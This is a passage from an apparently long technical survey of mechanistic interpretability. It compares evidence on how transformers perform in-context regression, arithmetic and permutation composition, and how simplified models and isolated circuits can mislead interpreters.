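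An interchange intervention could test whether the network uses a value that a probe can read, but only some values help distinguish between procedures. For example, the base prompt could have x = (1, 2) and y = (1, 3), and the source prompt could have Σxy = 10 and Σx² = 10. If a site holds Σxy, swapping in the source's value should give a slope of 10/5 = 2 under least squares and 0.2 × 10 = 2 under one gradient step, so the swap would show that the network uses Σxy but not which procedure it follows. If a site instead holds the inverse of Σx², the swap should change the slope from 1.4 to 7/10 = 0.7. A network that takes one gradient step of fixed size has no such site. To test for Newton's iteration, the investigator would swap the estimate M at successive layers and check whether the later layers continue from the new value. The probes and the comparison of layers don't change any activations,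 so they don't provide this kind of evidence.

### From stored tasks to ridge regression

All of these networks except the control were trained with new coefficients in every prompt. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, instead limited the number of different tasks. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 128 million noisy prompts with eight coefficients each, drawing each prompt's coefficients from a fixed set of tasks. Averaging over the tasks in that set gives the lowest possible training error, whereas ridge regression is best on new tasks.

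With up to about 64 training tasks, the network performed like the stored average, doing very well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more training tasks, it increasingly outperformed the stored average on new tasks, and with 32,768 it did as well as ridge regression.

To find out where the behaviour switches, the researchers kept the set of tasks fixed and trained on more prompts. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more training moved the network towards the stored average. Above it, more training led to ridge regression-like behaviour, even though the stored average would have had a lower training error.

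As the number of training tasks grows, the stored average and ridge regression give increasingly similar answers on those tasks, which makes it harder to tell which one the network matches. The researchers therefore also tested coefficients partway between those of two training tasks. At the midpoint, the network trained on 32 tasks did as badly as the stored average, and the one trained on 32,768 did as well as ridge regression.

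Limited room to store the tasks may contribute to the network's switch, but it can't be the whole explanation. Judging by its layer sizes, the network has about 1.6 million weights, and the coefficients of all the tasks at the threshold come to between 131,000 and 262,000 numbers. A smaller network with about 200,000 weights switched at between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, which is the same number of tasks per weight. However, widening the larger network didn't move the threshold. Giving each task more coefficients raised the threshold, although such tasks take more room to store. Stronger weight decay lowered it.

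The result also depends on when in training the network is tested. Below the threshold, small networks first moved towards ridge regression and then away from it as they learned the individual tasks, which is the reverse of the order in grokking. Stopping training early would have left a network much closer to a general method.

Garg and colleagues had already found that training on 10,000 different sets of coefficients was enough for low error on new problems. Using the best single stored set would have given an error of about 0.5. Both results rule out simple lookup in networks trained on enough tasks, but neither shows which steps the networks use instead.

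### Being able to run an algorithm and learning to run it

Several papers prove that a transformer's weights can be set so that it carries out a given procedure. Akyürek and colleagues proved this for a gradient descent step and for a ridge regression update that adds one example at a time. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves it for ridge regression and least squares, to any desired precision. Two papers from 2026, *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* and *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, construct transformers that compute the least-squares formula without iterating.

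These proofs show what transformers can represent. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that the constructions need specific weights, and that whether training finds them is a separate question.

In at least one case, the trained network can't be running the version of the algorithm used in the proof. The construction by Fu and colleagues needs *k* + 8 layers for *k* Newton iterations, so a 12-layer network could perform only four, but their trained 12-layer network matched 21 iterations. It may still run a more compact version of Newton's iteration. Akyürek and colleagues likewise found that trained networks came close to ridge regression with fewer hidden dimensions than their own construction seemed to require.

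Work since 2025 has not settled what standard transformers learn. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) says it is still unclear whether findings on simplified networks apply to standard transformers. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) describes a network with softmax attention as a sum of kernel regressors, which predict by averaging the known outputs, weighting each by how similar its input is to the new input.

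*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* also describes the experimental evidence that training produces gradient descent as unclear. The construction uses layer normalization to do the division that least squares requires, but the network in one of the paper's training runs may not have. Networks with the same design may therefore learn different procedures. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the training data also shapes the algorithm a network learns, which is consistent with the switch between stored tasks and ridge regression.

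We can therefore reasonably say that a single layer of linear attention, trained on suitable data, implements a gradient step. Standard deep transformers trained on regression behave like ridge regression or least squares on prompts similar to their training data, and their layers improve the prediction at the rate of a second-order method. The evidence doesn't yet show that they implement a particular algorithm.

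### Language models

Language models learn from text, not from millions of regression prompts, so even a firm result about the networks above might not apply to them. Fu and colleagues describe a 2023 disagreement on this point. One group concluded that language models learning from examples in a prompt behave much like models whose weights have been adjusted by gradient descent. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Shen and colleagues argued that real-world language models do not.

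The 2022 experiments don't settle this disagreement. Garg and colleagues left open how far their findings extend to large language models, and von Oswald and colleagues expected theirs to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. The threshold that Raventós and colleagues found is also hard to apply, because there is no agreed way to divide a large collection of text into tasks and count them.

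*Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) tests a language model directly on regression. It gives TinyLlama-1.1B random linear problems and compares the model's error with that of one gradient step and that of GD++. A similar error on one set of prompts would be weak evidence that the model runs the same algorithm. The study draws its inputs from a range between −α and α, so an investigator could get stronger evidence by keeping the step size fixed, varying α, and checking whether the model's individual predictions err in the same direction and by the same amount as those of gradient descent.

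## Arithmetic in language models under several tests

Researchers who have looked inside language models trained on ordinary text disagree about how the models do arithmetic. Some conclude that the models rely on a bag of heuristics, and others that they run a version of the Clock, the procedure found in small networks that do modular addition. Both conclusions rest partly on experiments with the same two models, GPT-J from 2021 and Pythia-6.9B from 2023.

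### From a circuit to its neurons

Nikankin and colleagues studied those two models and two versions of Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion weights. None had extra training in arithmetic. Each prompt was a bare expression such as "226-68=", with numbers from 0 to 300. The researchers found the circuit by activation patching, using an unrelated expression as the second input.

In Llama 3 8B, the first MLP layer adds information about each number. For example, one of its neurons responds to numbers near 17 or 170, and another to numbers that end in 8. Attention heads then copy the first number, the operation and the second number to the end of the prompt. From layer 16 onwards, the MLP layers build up the answer at that position.

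The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 across the four basic operations. This score measures how close the right answer's logit comes to the highest logit, not how often the circuit answers correctly. The researchers divided the right answer's logit by the highest logit, then rescaled this ratio so that the full model scores 1 and a model with every component set to its average scores 0. If the ratio for that averaged model is 0.5, a circuit that gives the right answer a logit of 19.6 and a wrong answer 20 has a ratio of 0.98 and a faithfulness of 0.96, even though it answers incorrectly.

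About 200 neurons in each later layer, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough for high faithfulness. This comes to about 3,200 neurons per operation across 16 layers. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it.

The researchers then compared every neuron with a list of rules. A range rule applies when an input or the answer lies between two limits. A remainder rule applies when it leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number, and a pattern rule applies when it has certain digits in certain places. Two other types cover pairs of equal numbers and, in division, small sets of unrelated answers. A neuron counts as following a rule if the inputs that activate it most overlap with the rule's inputs by at least 60%. By this standard, 91% of the neurons follow at least one rule.

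The threshold is much stricter for some rules than for others. By chance, an unrelated neuron would overlap by about 10% with a rule that applies to one input in ten, but by about 50% with a rule that applies to half of all inputs, such as "the answer is even". Comparing each neuron with many rules also makes accidental matches more likely, so the labels need support from ablation.

In one experiment, the researchers set all the neurons of one rule type to zero. Accuracy on prompts that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. In another experiment, they removed the neurons whose rules applied to a particular prompt. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

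These results fit a bag of heuristics, but they would also fit a more orderly set of rules, because removing the rule for answers that end in 8 damages those answers whether or not the network has a matching rule for every other digit. The results don't fit a lookup table, where removing a component should affect individual answers, or a column adder with a single component for the carry.

The study's explanation of errors is its weakest part. The researchers suspected that Llama 3 8B might fail on prompts to which too few rules apply. But when they compared 50 prompts it got right with 50 it got wrong, the wrong ones had more matching neurons on average. The neurons' total contribution to the right answer's logit was slightly higher on the prompts the model got right. However, the output depends on how far the right answer's logit exceeds those of other answers, which this total doesn't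 measure. Almost any cause of error would also be expected to lower the right answer's logit. Using the neurons' rules to predict which wrong answer the model gives would be a stronger test.

The rules don't seem to have replaced an earlier method. In Pythia-6.9B, neurons took on their final rules gradually between training steps 23,000 and 143,000. But the model was already good at arithmetic at step 23,000, so an earlier abrupt change would have gone unnoticed.

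### Rough size and exact remainders

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) describe a model's logits, its scores for each possible answer, as a sum of waves. They trained GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights, to add two numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7% of new sums right. They then plotted how much each component of the model raised or lowered the logit of every number from 0 to 520, and split these curves into waves of different lengths.

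A wave that repeats every 520 numbers gives almost the same score to 108 and 109, so it can indicate only the answer's rough size. A wave that repeats every 2 numbers gives higher scores to either all the even numbers or all the odd ones. On 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 gave higher scores to even numbers. The strongest short waves repeated every 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 numbers.

The researchers removed either the long waves or the short ones, with the boundary at a period of about 10. The table gives the model's accuracy afterwards:

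| Waves removed | From attention layers | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The kinds of error are more informative than the accuracy. Removing the long waves from the MLP layers made answers wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but left the last digit right. Removing the short waves from the attention layers caused errors of less than 6. These errors are consistent with the long waves determining the answer's size and the short waves determining its last digit.

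Removing the short waves from both the MLP and attention layers lowers accuracy by 73 percentage points, while the drops from removing them from each kind of layer separately add up to 23. So the MLP layers probably supply some of the same information as the attention layers, even though removing the short waves from the MLP layers alone seems harmless.

The short waves come from training on text. GPT-2 XL trained on the sums alone had no such waves and reached only 94.4% accuracy. GPT-2 small trained the same way reached 54%, but it reached 100% when its number tokens started with values from a model trained on text.

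The evidence is weaker for models that had no extra training on addition. Zhou and colleagues found similar waves in GPT-J when they put four worked examples in the prompt, and 93% of its errors were multiples of 10. All of GPT-4's errors were also multiples of 10, but the researchers couldn't look inside the model. A lost carry also produces an error of exactly ten, so these errors don't show that a model uses waves.

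### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the internal state for a number *a* as a weighted combination of *a* itself and its position on four circles:

*a*, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

With only one circle, these values trace out a helix, which goes round and rises as the number grows.

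To check whether GPT-J uses this structure, the researchers patched the first number in a sum with a state computed from the formula instead of a real one. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the target answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real state. Patching in only the nine directions in which the real states vary most raised it by 6.1, and a polynomial fit raised it by 3.1. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it can fit any data.

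Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J then adds the way the Clock does. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for both numbers to the end of the prompt. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert this into logits. They also fitted a formula with the same four periods to the inputs of 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total. Replacing the real inputs with the formula's values preserved about 75% of these neurons' performance.

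The account lacks direct evidence for the addition step. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the multiplication of sines and cosines that the Clock requires. They infer it from the helix for the sum, but any method that computes the sum could produce that helix. They acknowledge that the Clock may be only one of several methods the models use.

The description is also less compact than it looks. The formula for a number's state is short, but the formula for the neurons has 27 constants per neuron, or about 124,000 in all. That is far fewer than the 46 million values it replaces, but many more than the 10,000 answers in a full table of the sums.

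### When rules add up to an algorithm

A neuron whose activity repeats every 10 numbers depends on the last digit, and one whose activity repeats every 2 depends on whether the number is odd or even. Over a limited set of numbers, a wave with a long period can look like a rule about whether a number falls within a certain range. The heuristics and the waves may therefore be two descriptions of much the same neurons.

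The example 226 − 68 shows how such rules can combine. Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron for answers between 150 and 180. The other three rules here are invented for this example, but they belong to types on their list:

| Rule added | Answers still possible |
|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 31 numbers |
| Ends in 8 | 158, 168, 178 |
| Leaves remainder 2 on division by 4 | 158, 178 |
| Leaves remainder 2 on division by 3 | 158 |

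No rule computes the answer by itself, and the order of the rules doesn't matter, so they fit the definition of a bag of heuristics. But if the network has rules for all ten last digits, all four remainders on division by 4 and all three on division by 3, then together they narrow the answer to one number in every 60 (for example, 38, 98, 158, 218 and so on). A rough estimate less than 30 away from the true answer is then enough to choose the right one.

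The network can also work out these remainders without borrowing. For the last digit, 6 − 8 is −2, which wraps around to 8. Divided by 4, 226 and 68 leave remainders of 2 and 0, and the difference is 2. Divided by 3, they leave 1 and 2, and the difference is −1, which wraps around to 2. A short procedure for subtraction is then to find the three remainders, estimate the size of the answer, and choose the number nearest the estimate that has those remainders. This works whenever the estimate is close enough. It can reasonably be called an algorithm, although a network could carry it out with a few dozen rules whose outputs are added together in no particular order.

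Combining an estimate with remainders is a general algorithm only if the network can add more remainders as the numbers grow. When the candidate answers are 60 apart, the estimate has to be within 30, which is 0.03% of an answer near 100,000. Including the remainder from division by 7 would increase the spacing to 420, but a trained network can't add a new family of rules when it is given a larger number.

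In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues described a simpler combination in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic. In their account, one path estimates the size of the sum while a parallel path works out its last digit. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, list this as an alternative to the bag of heuristics, but it could equally be a small, well-organized bag of heuristics. Numbers ending in the same digit are at least 10 apart, so an estimate less than 5 away from the true sum is needed to pick out the right one. For 347 + 285, an estimate of 629 gives the correct answer, 632, because that is the nearest number ending in 2, but an estimate of 626 gives 622.

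### Addition inside questions about months

If a model has one procedure for addition, it may use that procedure in other tasks that involve adding. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February, even though it represents months on a circle and could in principle move six places around it.

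They used distributed alignment search to find where the model combines the two inputs. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap either the starting month or the number of months to add, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) above 95%. Just after that MLP, they could swap the resulting month.

They also swapped states between tasks. Inserting the total from a plain sum into a question about months made the model name the corresponding month about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly. Inserting the state from a question about months into a plain sum produced the intermediate total in over 60% of cases. The state distinguished 9 from 21, although both stand for September. For "twenty months after October", the model often had the correct total, 30, but failed to convert it into a month.

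Only 28 neurons in layer 18 write strongly to the part of the state that holds the sum. They form groups whose activity repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. Setting all 28 to zero reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and removing all the other neurons in that layer's MLP left accuracy at 86%. The other layers were intact, so this doesn't show that the 28 neurons can add by themselves.

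Feucht and colleagues could also make the model answer as if it had reached a different total by setting the positions on the circles to match that total. One formula worked for every total they tried, which suggests that the rules share a common format. But they had to amplify the signals to ten times their normal strength, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how the model behaves without intervention.

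Inserting the state from "six months after August" into a plain sum raised the probability of both 14 and 114. All six periods divide 100, so these groups can't distinguish numbers that are 100 apart. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds in questions about months because the totals are always small.

### The same sum in symbols, words and code

Naganna and colleagues tested whether three Llama 3 models use the same neurons when a calculation appears as symbols, as Python code and as a word problem. They ranked the neurons separately for each format and kept those that ranked near the top in all three. Then, for calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one.

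In Llama 3 8B, this repaired over 97% of addition and subtraction failures and 80% to 85% of multiplication failures. Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons repaired almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from a shared circuit in the wrong state rather than from different circuits.

This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The successful run had already worked out the answer, and the copied neurons help write it to the output, so the transplant may have delivered a finished answer instead of repairing the calculation. The transplant does show that the neurons' activity can produce the right answer in a different format, which we wouldn't expect if each format had a separate bag of heuristics.

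The neurons' rule types were less consistent. Only 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same rule types in all three formats, though the figure was 53.9% for addition alone. Partial agreement was much more common. The neurons may do somewhat different things in each format, or the 60% threshold may make the labels unreliable.

### What the choice of inputs leaves out

All of these accounts come from small numbers:

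| Study | Models | Numbers | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and 70B | 0 to 300 | One per number |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mainly GPT-2 XL, after extra training | 0 to 260 | One per number |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | 0 to 99 | One per number |
| Feucht and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 1 to 100 in plain sums | One per number |
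| Naganna and colleagues | Three Llama 3 models | Answers from 0 to 999 | One per number |
| Juan and colleagues | Mainly Gemma4-12B | 0 to 99 | One per digit |

A model that receives 226 as one token and returns 158 as one token never has to carry or borrow between tokens. Longer numbers take several tokens, and none of these accounts explains how the model would connect those tokens. Nikankin and colleagues note that the conclusions might differ for models that read one digit at a time.

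Gemma4-12B is such a model, and the wave-like part of its state accounts for much less of its behaviour than it does in Llama 3.1 8B. Juan and colleagues also found that the model has information about the later digits before it writes the first one. They took pairs of answers with the same first digit and swapped the part of the state that doesn't affect the digit the model is about to write. The first digit stayed the same, and the next one changed as predicted in 77.6% of cases.

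Even going from two digits to three can affect how a language model represents numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a sharp break at 100 in GPT-J's representations, and they fitted their helix model only to numbers below 100.

Most of the studies also looked for the mechanism only in prompts that the model answered correctly. This reduces noise, but it removes the inputs on which a bag of heuristics is most likely to differ from a general algorithm. GPT-J gets 80.5% of sums up to 99 + 99 right, so an account that explained every correct answer and no errors would cover 80.5% of the model's answers. The filter can also remove a different share of the prompts in each format. On the same 2,520 multiplications, Llama 3 8B got 97% right when they were written as code, 75% as symbols and 65% as word problems.

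Problems with three numbers can be a harder test than problems with larger numbers. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) tested GPT-NeoX-20B, a 2022 model that does well with two numbers. On problems such as 75 + 16 − 48, it got at most 12% right. A model that could apply a two-number procedure twice would solve these. The result doesn't carry over to later models, since Levy and Geva had to give GPT-4o sums of 15 numbers to collect enough errors.

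### Disagreements about facts and about the word "algorithm"

None of these studies has shown a language model running a general algorithm. Part of the dispute is about terminology. Nikankin and colleagues reserve "algorithm" for a robust method that generalizes, like column addition, while Kantamneni and Tegmark use it for a procedure with a clear mathematical description. GPT-J could run an algorithm by the second definition and still get a fifth of its sums wrong.

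Whether the rules have an order also depends partly on definitions. Nikankin and colleagues describe the rules as an unordered combination, but some of their neurons respond to only one of the two numbers and prepare information for later neurons. In questions about months, the model has to reach a total before converting it. The rules that favour particular answers may add up in any order, but the whole computation has steps.

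One factual disagreement is about which remainders the models use. Nikankin and colleagues matched neurons to divisors such as 3, 7 and 11, while the studies of waves mainly found periods that fit the decimal system, such as 2, 5 and 10. A few neurons could follow a rule about division by 3 without producing a visible wave in the model as a whole, but some of the matches could also be artifacts of the matching threshold. Removing the neurons matched to division by 3 would help to decide, because if the label is right, the model should start to confuse answers that leave different remainders when divided by 3.

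Findings also differ on which layers produce the last digit of the answer. In GPT-2 XL, the attention layers directly supply much of the information about that digit. In Llama 3 8B, the important attention heads only copy the inputs, and the MLP layers do the remaining computation. The models differ in design and training, so these findings could both be correct.

It is also unclear whether any of these models multiplies sines and cosines, as the Clock requires. Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B multiply two readings of the internal state, so they could do this if each reading came from a different input. Feucht and colleagues found this arrangement in about 17 of the 28 neurons on questions about months, weekdays and hours. But in plain addition, all 28 neurons mixed the two numbers in both readings.

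Finally, nobody has established whether the families of rules are complete. A procedure based on remainders needs a working rule for every last digit, but Nikankin and colleagues report that some neurons fail to respond to many of the inputs their rule should cover. If other neurons respond to those inputs, the model has a systematic method for the range tested. Otherwise, it has an incomplete set of heuristics, and its errors should be concentrated on the inputs they miss.

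## When the tests contradict each other

The studies of arithmetic disagree partly because they examined different models on different prompts. A conflict is easier to analyse when researchers run the tests on a single network, or on networks trained the same way on one task.

### Two accounts of combining shuffles

A permutation of five cards in numbered positions is a way of rearranging them, such as swapping the cards in positions 1 and 5. There are 120 permutations, and applying two in a row always has the same effect as applying a single one. The network's task is to output that single permutation for each of the 14,400 ordered pairs.

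Two groups of researchers trained the same design of network on this task, with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, and reached different conclusions about how it works. According to *A Toy Model of Universality*, the network multiplies matrices. Every permutation has a matrix, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

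1. The first layer of weights looks up a matrix for each shuffle.
2. The neurons multiply the two matrices.
3. For each possible answer *c*, the output weights multiply the result by the matrix that undoes *c*, then add up the numbers on the diagonal. This total is highest when *c* is right.

The Clock is a special case in which the matrices are rotations. For five cards there are several suitable sets of matrices, and the main network used two. One set contains only the numbers +1 and −1, which record whether a shuffle amounts to an even or odd number of swaps. The other contains 4 × 4 matrices. The totals from step 3 for these two sets together accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's logits. Removing the 4 × 4 product from the neurons' activations raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 that uniform guessing would give.

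In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) found neurons that sort shuffles into sets called *cosets*. A typical coset contains the 24 shuffles that move the card in position 5 to position 1. Suppose the first shuffle moves the card in position 5 to position *k*, and the second moves the card in position *j* to position 1. The card that started in position 5 ends up in position 1 exactly when *j* = *k*. In their example, a neuron receives 2*k* − 6 from the first shuffle and 6 − 2*j* from the second. The sum is 2(*k* − *j*), which is zero only in that case.

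The neuron is active only when the sum is positive, so a second neuron with the signs reversed covers the cases where *k* is smaller than *j*. If either neuron is active, the card can't have ended up in position 1, and the output weights lower the score of every shuffle that would put it there. Neurons for the 25 combinations of starting and final position are enough to identify any shuffle.

Almost all the neurons in 128 networks fitted some coset. Under a strict definition of fit, the median network had 24 neurons that didn't, and removing them usually left accuracy at 100%.

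The logits don't show which account is correct. For the 4 × 4 matrices, the total in step 3 equals the number of cards that *c* and the right answer put in the same position, minus 1. The right answer scores 4, and no other answer scores above 2, because two shuffles that agree on four cards must agree on the fifth. A network that counts shared cosets would produce the same scores without multiplying any matrices. Stander and colleagues looked for the 4 × 4 multiplication inside their networks and didn't find it.

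They also compared the neurons' output weights, on which the accounts differ. The average correlation was 81.4% between neurons for the same coset, but −0.2% between neurons that often use the same matrices and belong only to related families of cosets. This favours cosets as a description of what the neurons do.

### Turning the accounts into proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* that both accounts describe individual neurons correctly but don't explain how the neurons work together. The neuron in the example assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five positions. Under the coset account, each neuron could have its own five values, but in many networks all 25 combinations share one set of values. In an idealized network of this kind, the right answer's lead is therefore the same for every pair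 of shuffles.

This also explains why the matrices seemed important. The shared values come from five evenly spaced points in a four-dimensional space, and the 4 × 4 matrices rearrange these points just as the shuffles rearrange the cards.

To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned them into compact proofs. Each proof builds an idealized network from the explanation, calculates the right answer's lead in it, and checks whether the real network's logits could differ by enough to cancel that lead. With shared values, one run of the idealized network is enough to find the lead. They tried this on 100 networks:

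| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Cosets | 0% | Not reported |
| Shared values, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Shared values, the 55 networks without a known mismatch | 91.7% | Not reported |

The guarantee averaged 50.4% because it was close to 100% for about half of the networks and zero for most of the others. In 45 networks, the researchers found that the values varied between neurons or some of the 25 combinations were missing, which didn't match their account. They got no useful guarantee from the matrix account alone, which doesn't explain the neurons' part of the multiplication.

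A guarantee of 0% shows that the coset account is too incomplete to support this proof. It doesn't refute the account, because the proof assumes the worst about everything the account leaves open. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have assumed more than necessary.

Stander's group had also altered their networks to test the coset account. Wu's group made the same changes to networks trained on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the task has no useful cosets, so the coset account can't be correct for those networks.

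| Change to the network | Accuracy, shuffles | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights that read the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Make the neurons respond to negative sums as well as positive ones | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise that raises the neurons' inputs on average | 88% | 49.80% |
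| Add noise that lowers them on average | 98% | 83.17% |

Every change affected both tasks in the same direction. The measurements were sound, but they couldn't confirm the coset account because networks that use another algorithm give similar results.

The studies used the same architecture and task, and disagreed mainly because they analyzed the networks at different levels of detail. One can read the matrix product from the networks' neurons, but any method that finds the right shuffle could make the product readable. Similarly, the helix for a sum in GPT-J doesn't show how the model added. The evidence therefore didn't establish that the neurons carry out a general matrix multiplication.

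The account with shared values also explains why networks learned one set of 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another of the same size. A complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the set learned more often and 100 for the other.

### Simplified networks that fail on new inputs

Researchers often simplify a network before interpreting it, then check that the simplified version gives the same answers. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether this agreement extends to unfamiliar inputs. They trained two-layer transformers to close brackets in the right order, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. The networks' accuracy was perfect on familiar arrangements, almost perfect on new ones, and about 75% on deeper nesting.

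An attention head determines which positions to draw on by comparing two lists of numbers, a query and a key. The researchers simplified the network by keeping only the directions in which the queries and keys varied most. With four directions left, it made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements, but it often differed on new ones, where the original performed well. Someone who studied only the simplified version could have concluded that the network relied on heuristics for familiar arrangements.

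Another simplification was misleading in the opposite direction. It made the second-layer head put all its attention on the highest-scoring position. The simplified network matched the original except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate, so it would have made the original look more general than it was.

The directions with the most variation aren't necessarily the ones a computation needs. They seem to capture coarse features, such as whether a bracket is at an odd or even depth, while finer distinctions depend on directions with less variation. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows the same problem in a network that outputs an easy feature and a hard one. With two directions kept, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it did no better than chance on the hard one until at least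 four were kept.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger networks trained to continue Java code. The simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but no less well on more deeply nested Java. The gap was larger for closing brackets and repeated names than for spaces and keywords. In one network, simplifying one attention head reduced agreement with the original on repeated names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. The method may therefore be least reliable on the parts of a task that most resemble an algorithm.

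Only the inputs changed between these comparisons, and both measurements were correct. Agreement on familiar inputs shows that the simplified version is a good substitute for the network there, but its failures on other inputs may come from the simplification and not the network.

### A circuit that outperforms its network

The circuit for indirect object identification has a similar problem. Its three-step algorithm removes any repeated name and outputs the one that is left. In "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary was tired, so John gave a drink to", both names occur twice, so the algorithm would remove both and leave no name to output.

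*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the circuit on variants of this kind. The circuit still solved them, and did significantly better than the full network. A faithful circuit should reproduce the network's mistakes too, so the circuit's success doesn't show that the network runs a general algorithm.

The extra accuracy comes from the way researchers isolate a circuit. On the original prompts, only "John" is repeated, so the heads that turn attention away from the repeated name need information only from the second "John". The isolated circuit keeps that route and cuts the others. On the new prompts, "Mary" is repeated too, and the cut routes would presumably have carried that information. Without them, one of these heads, number 6 in layer 8, receives information only about "John" and suppresses the wrong answer every time. The paper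 calls this *S2 hacking*, after the label for the second mention of the subject.

The original faithfulness score correctly measured whether the circuit could stand in for the network on sentences with one repeated name, where S2 hacking doesn't occur. On the new prompts, the circuit can't stand in for the network, and the three-step description doesn't cover what the isolated circuit does. To find out how the network itself handles two repeated names, an investigator would have to look for the circuit again using the new prompts.

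### A query writer that seems to ignore the database

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, report a conflict between accuracy and an internal test. Their models turn English requests into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. For example, "Pull up url from safekeeping copy" should become "SELECT website FROM backup". The requests use synonyms for the database's table and column names, so a model should look up the real names in the *schema*, which lists them. They trained one small model with the schema in its prompts and an otherwise identical one without it.

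| Schema in training | Schema in test | Whole query right | Table and column names right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 72.1% | 93.5% |
| No | Yes | 10.4% | 83.6% |
| Yes | No | 0.0% | 40.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 94.0% | 99.1% |

The model trained without the schema got 93.5% of names right on unseen requests. It must have learned which names usually go with which words, since it had no schema to use.

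The internal test used 100 pairs of prompts that differed in one word of the schema. A pair passed if the change shifted the model's preference between two answers enough, patching a single layer at that word restored at least 90% of the shift, and a layer that worked for many other pairs also worked for this one. The model trained with the schema passed on 76 pairs and the other model on 59. Habibi and colleagues conclude that the internal test detects a failure that can't be seen from accuracy.

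But the 93.5% comes from prompts without a schema, while every prompt in the internal test had one. When the schema is included for both models, ordinary accuracy on whole queries is 94.0% against 10.4%, which separates them much better than the internal test does. The second model's apparent success depends on using the prompts it was trained on and scoring names instead of whole queries.

The internal test is also too easy to pass. The two prompts in a pair differ in only one word, so restoring the activation at that word in an early layer undoes most of the change in almost any network. Layers 0 to 2 accounted for 89% of the passes by the model trained with the schema. Passing therefore shows that the word affects the answer, but is little evidence of a circuit that checks the schema. The overall difference between the models is also reported inconsistently, as 1.23 logits in the text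 and 0.93 in the table.

The high accuracy and the lower pass rate measured different things on different prompts. The internal test may still help locate where a model processes the schema, but the researchers acknowledge that its pass mark needs calibration.

### How to resolve a conflict

The pattern of disagreement often suggests what to check next:

| Tests | How they disagree | What this suggests | Next check |
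|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy and longer inputs | High, then low | Heuristics, a built-in size limit or untrained positions | Put short problems in late positions |
| Random tests and adversarial search | No failures, then many of one kind | Rules with a rare gap | Train on the failures and search again |
| Patching and ablation | Large effect, then little damage | A backup, or a component that counteracts the one removed | Remove or freeze the later components too |
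| IIA with a flexible map and with a rotation | High, then low | The map does the computation, or the network stores the variable non-linearly | Fit both maps to an untrained copy and test new values |
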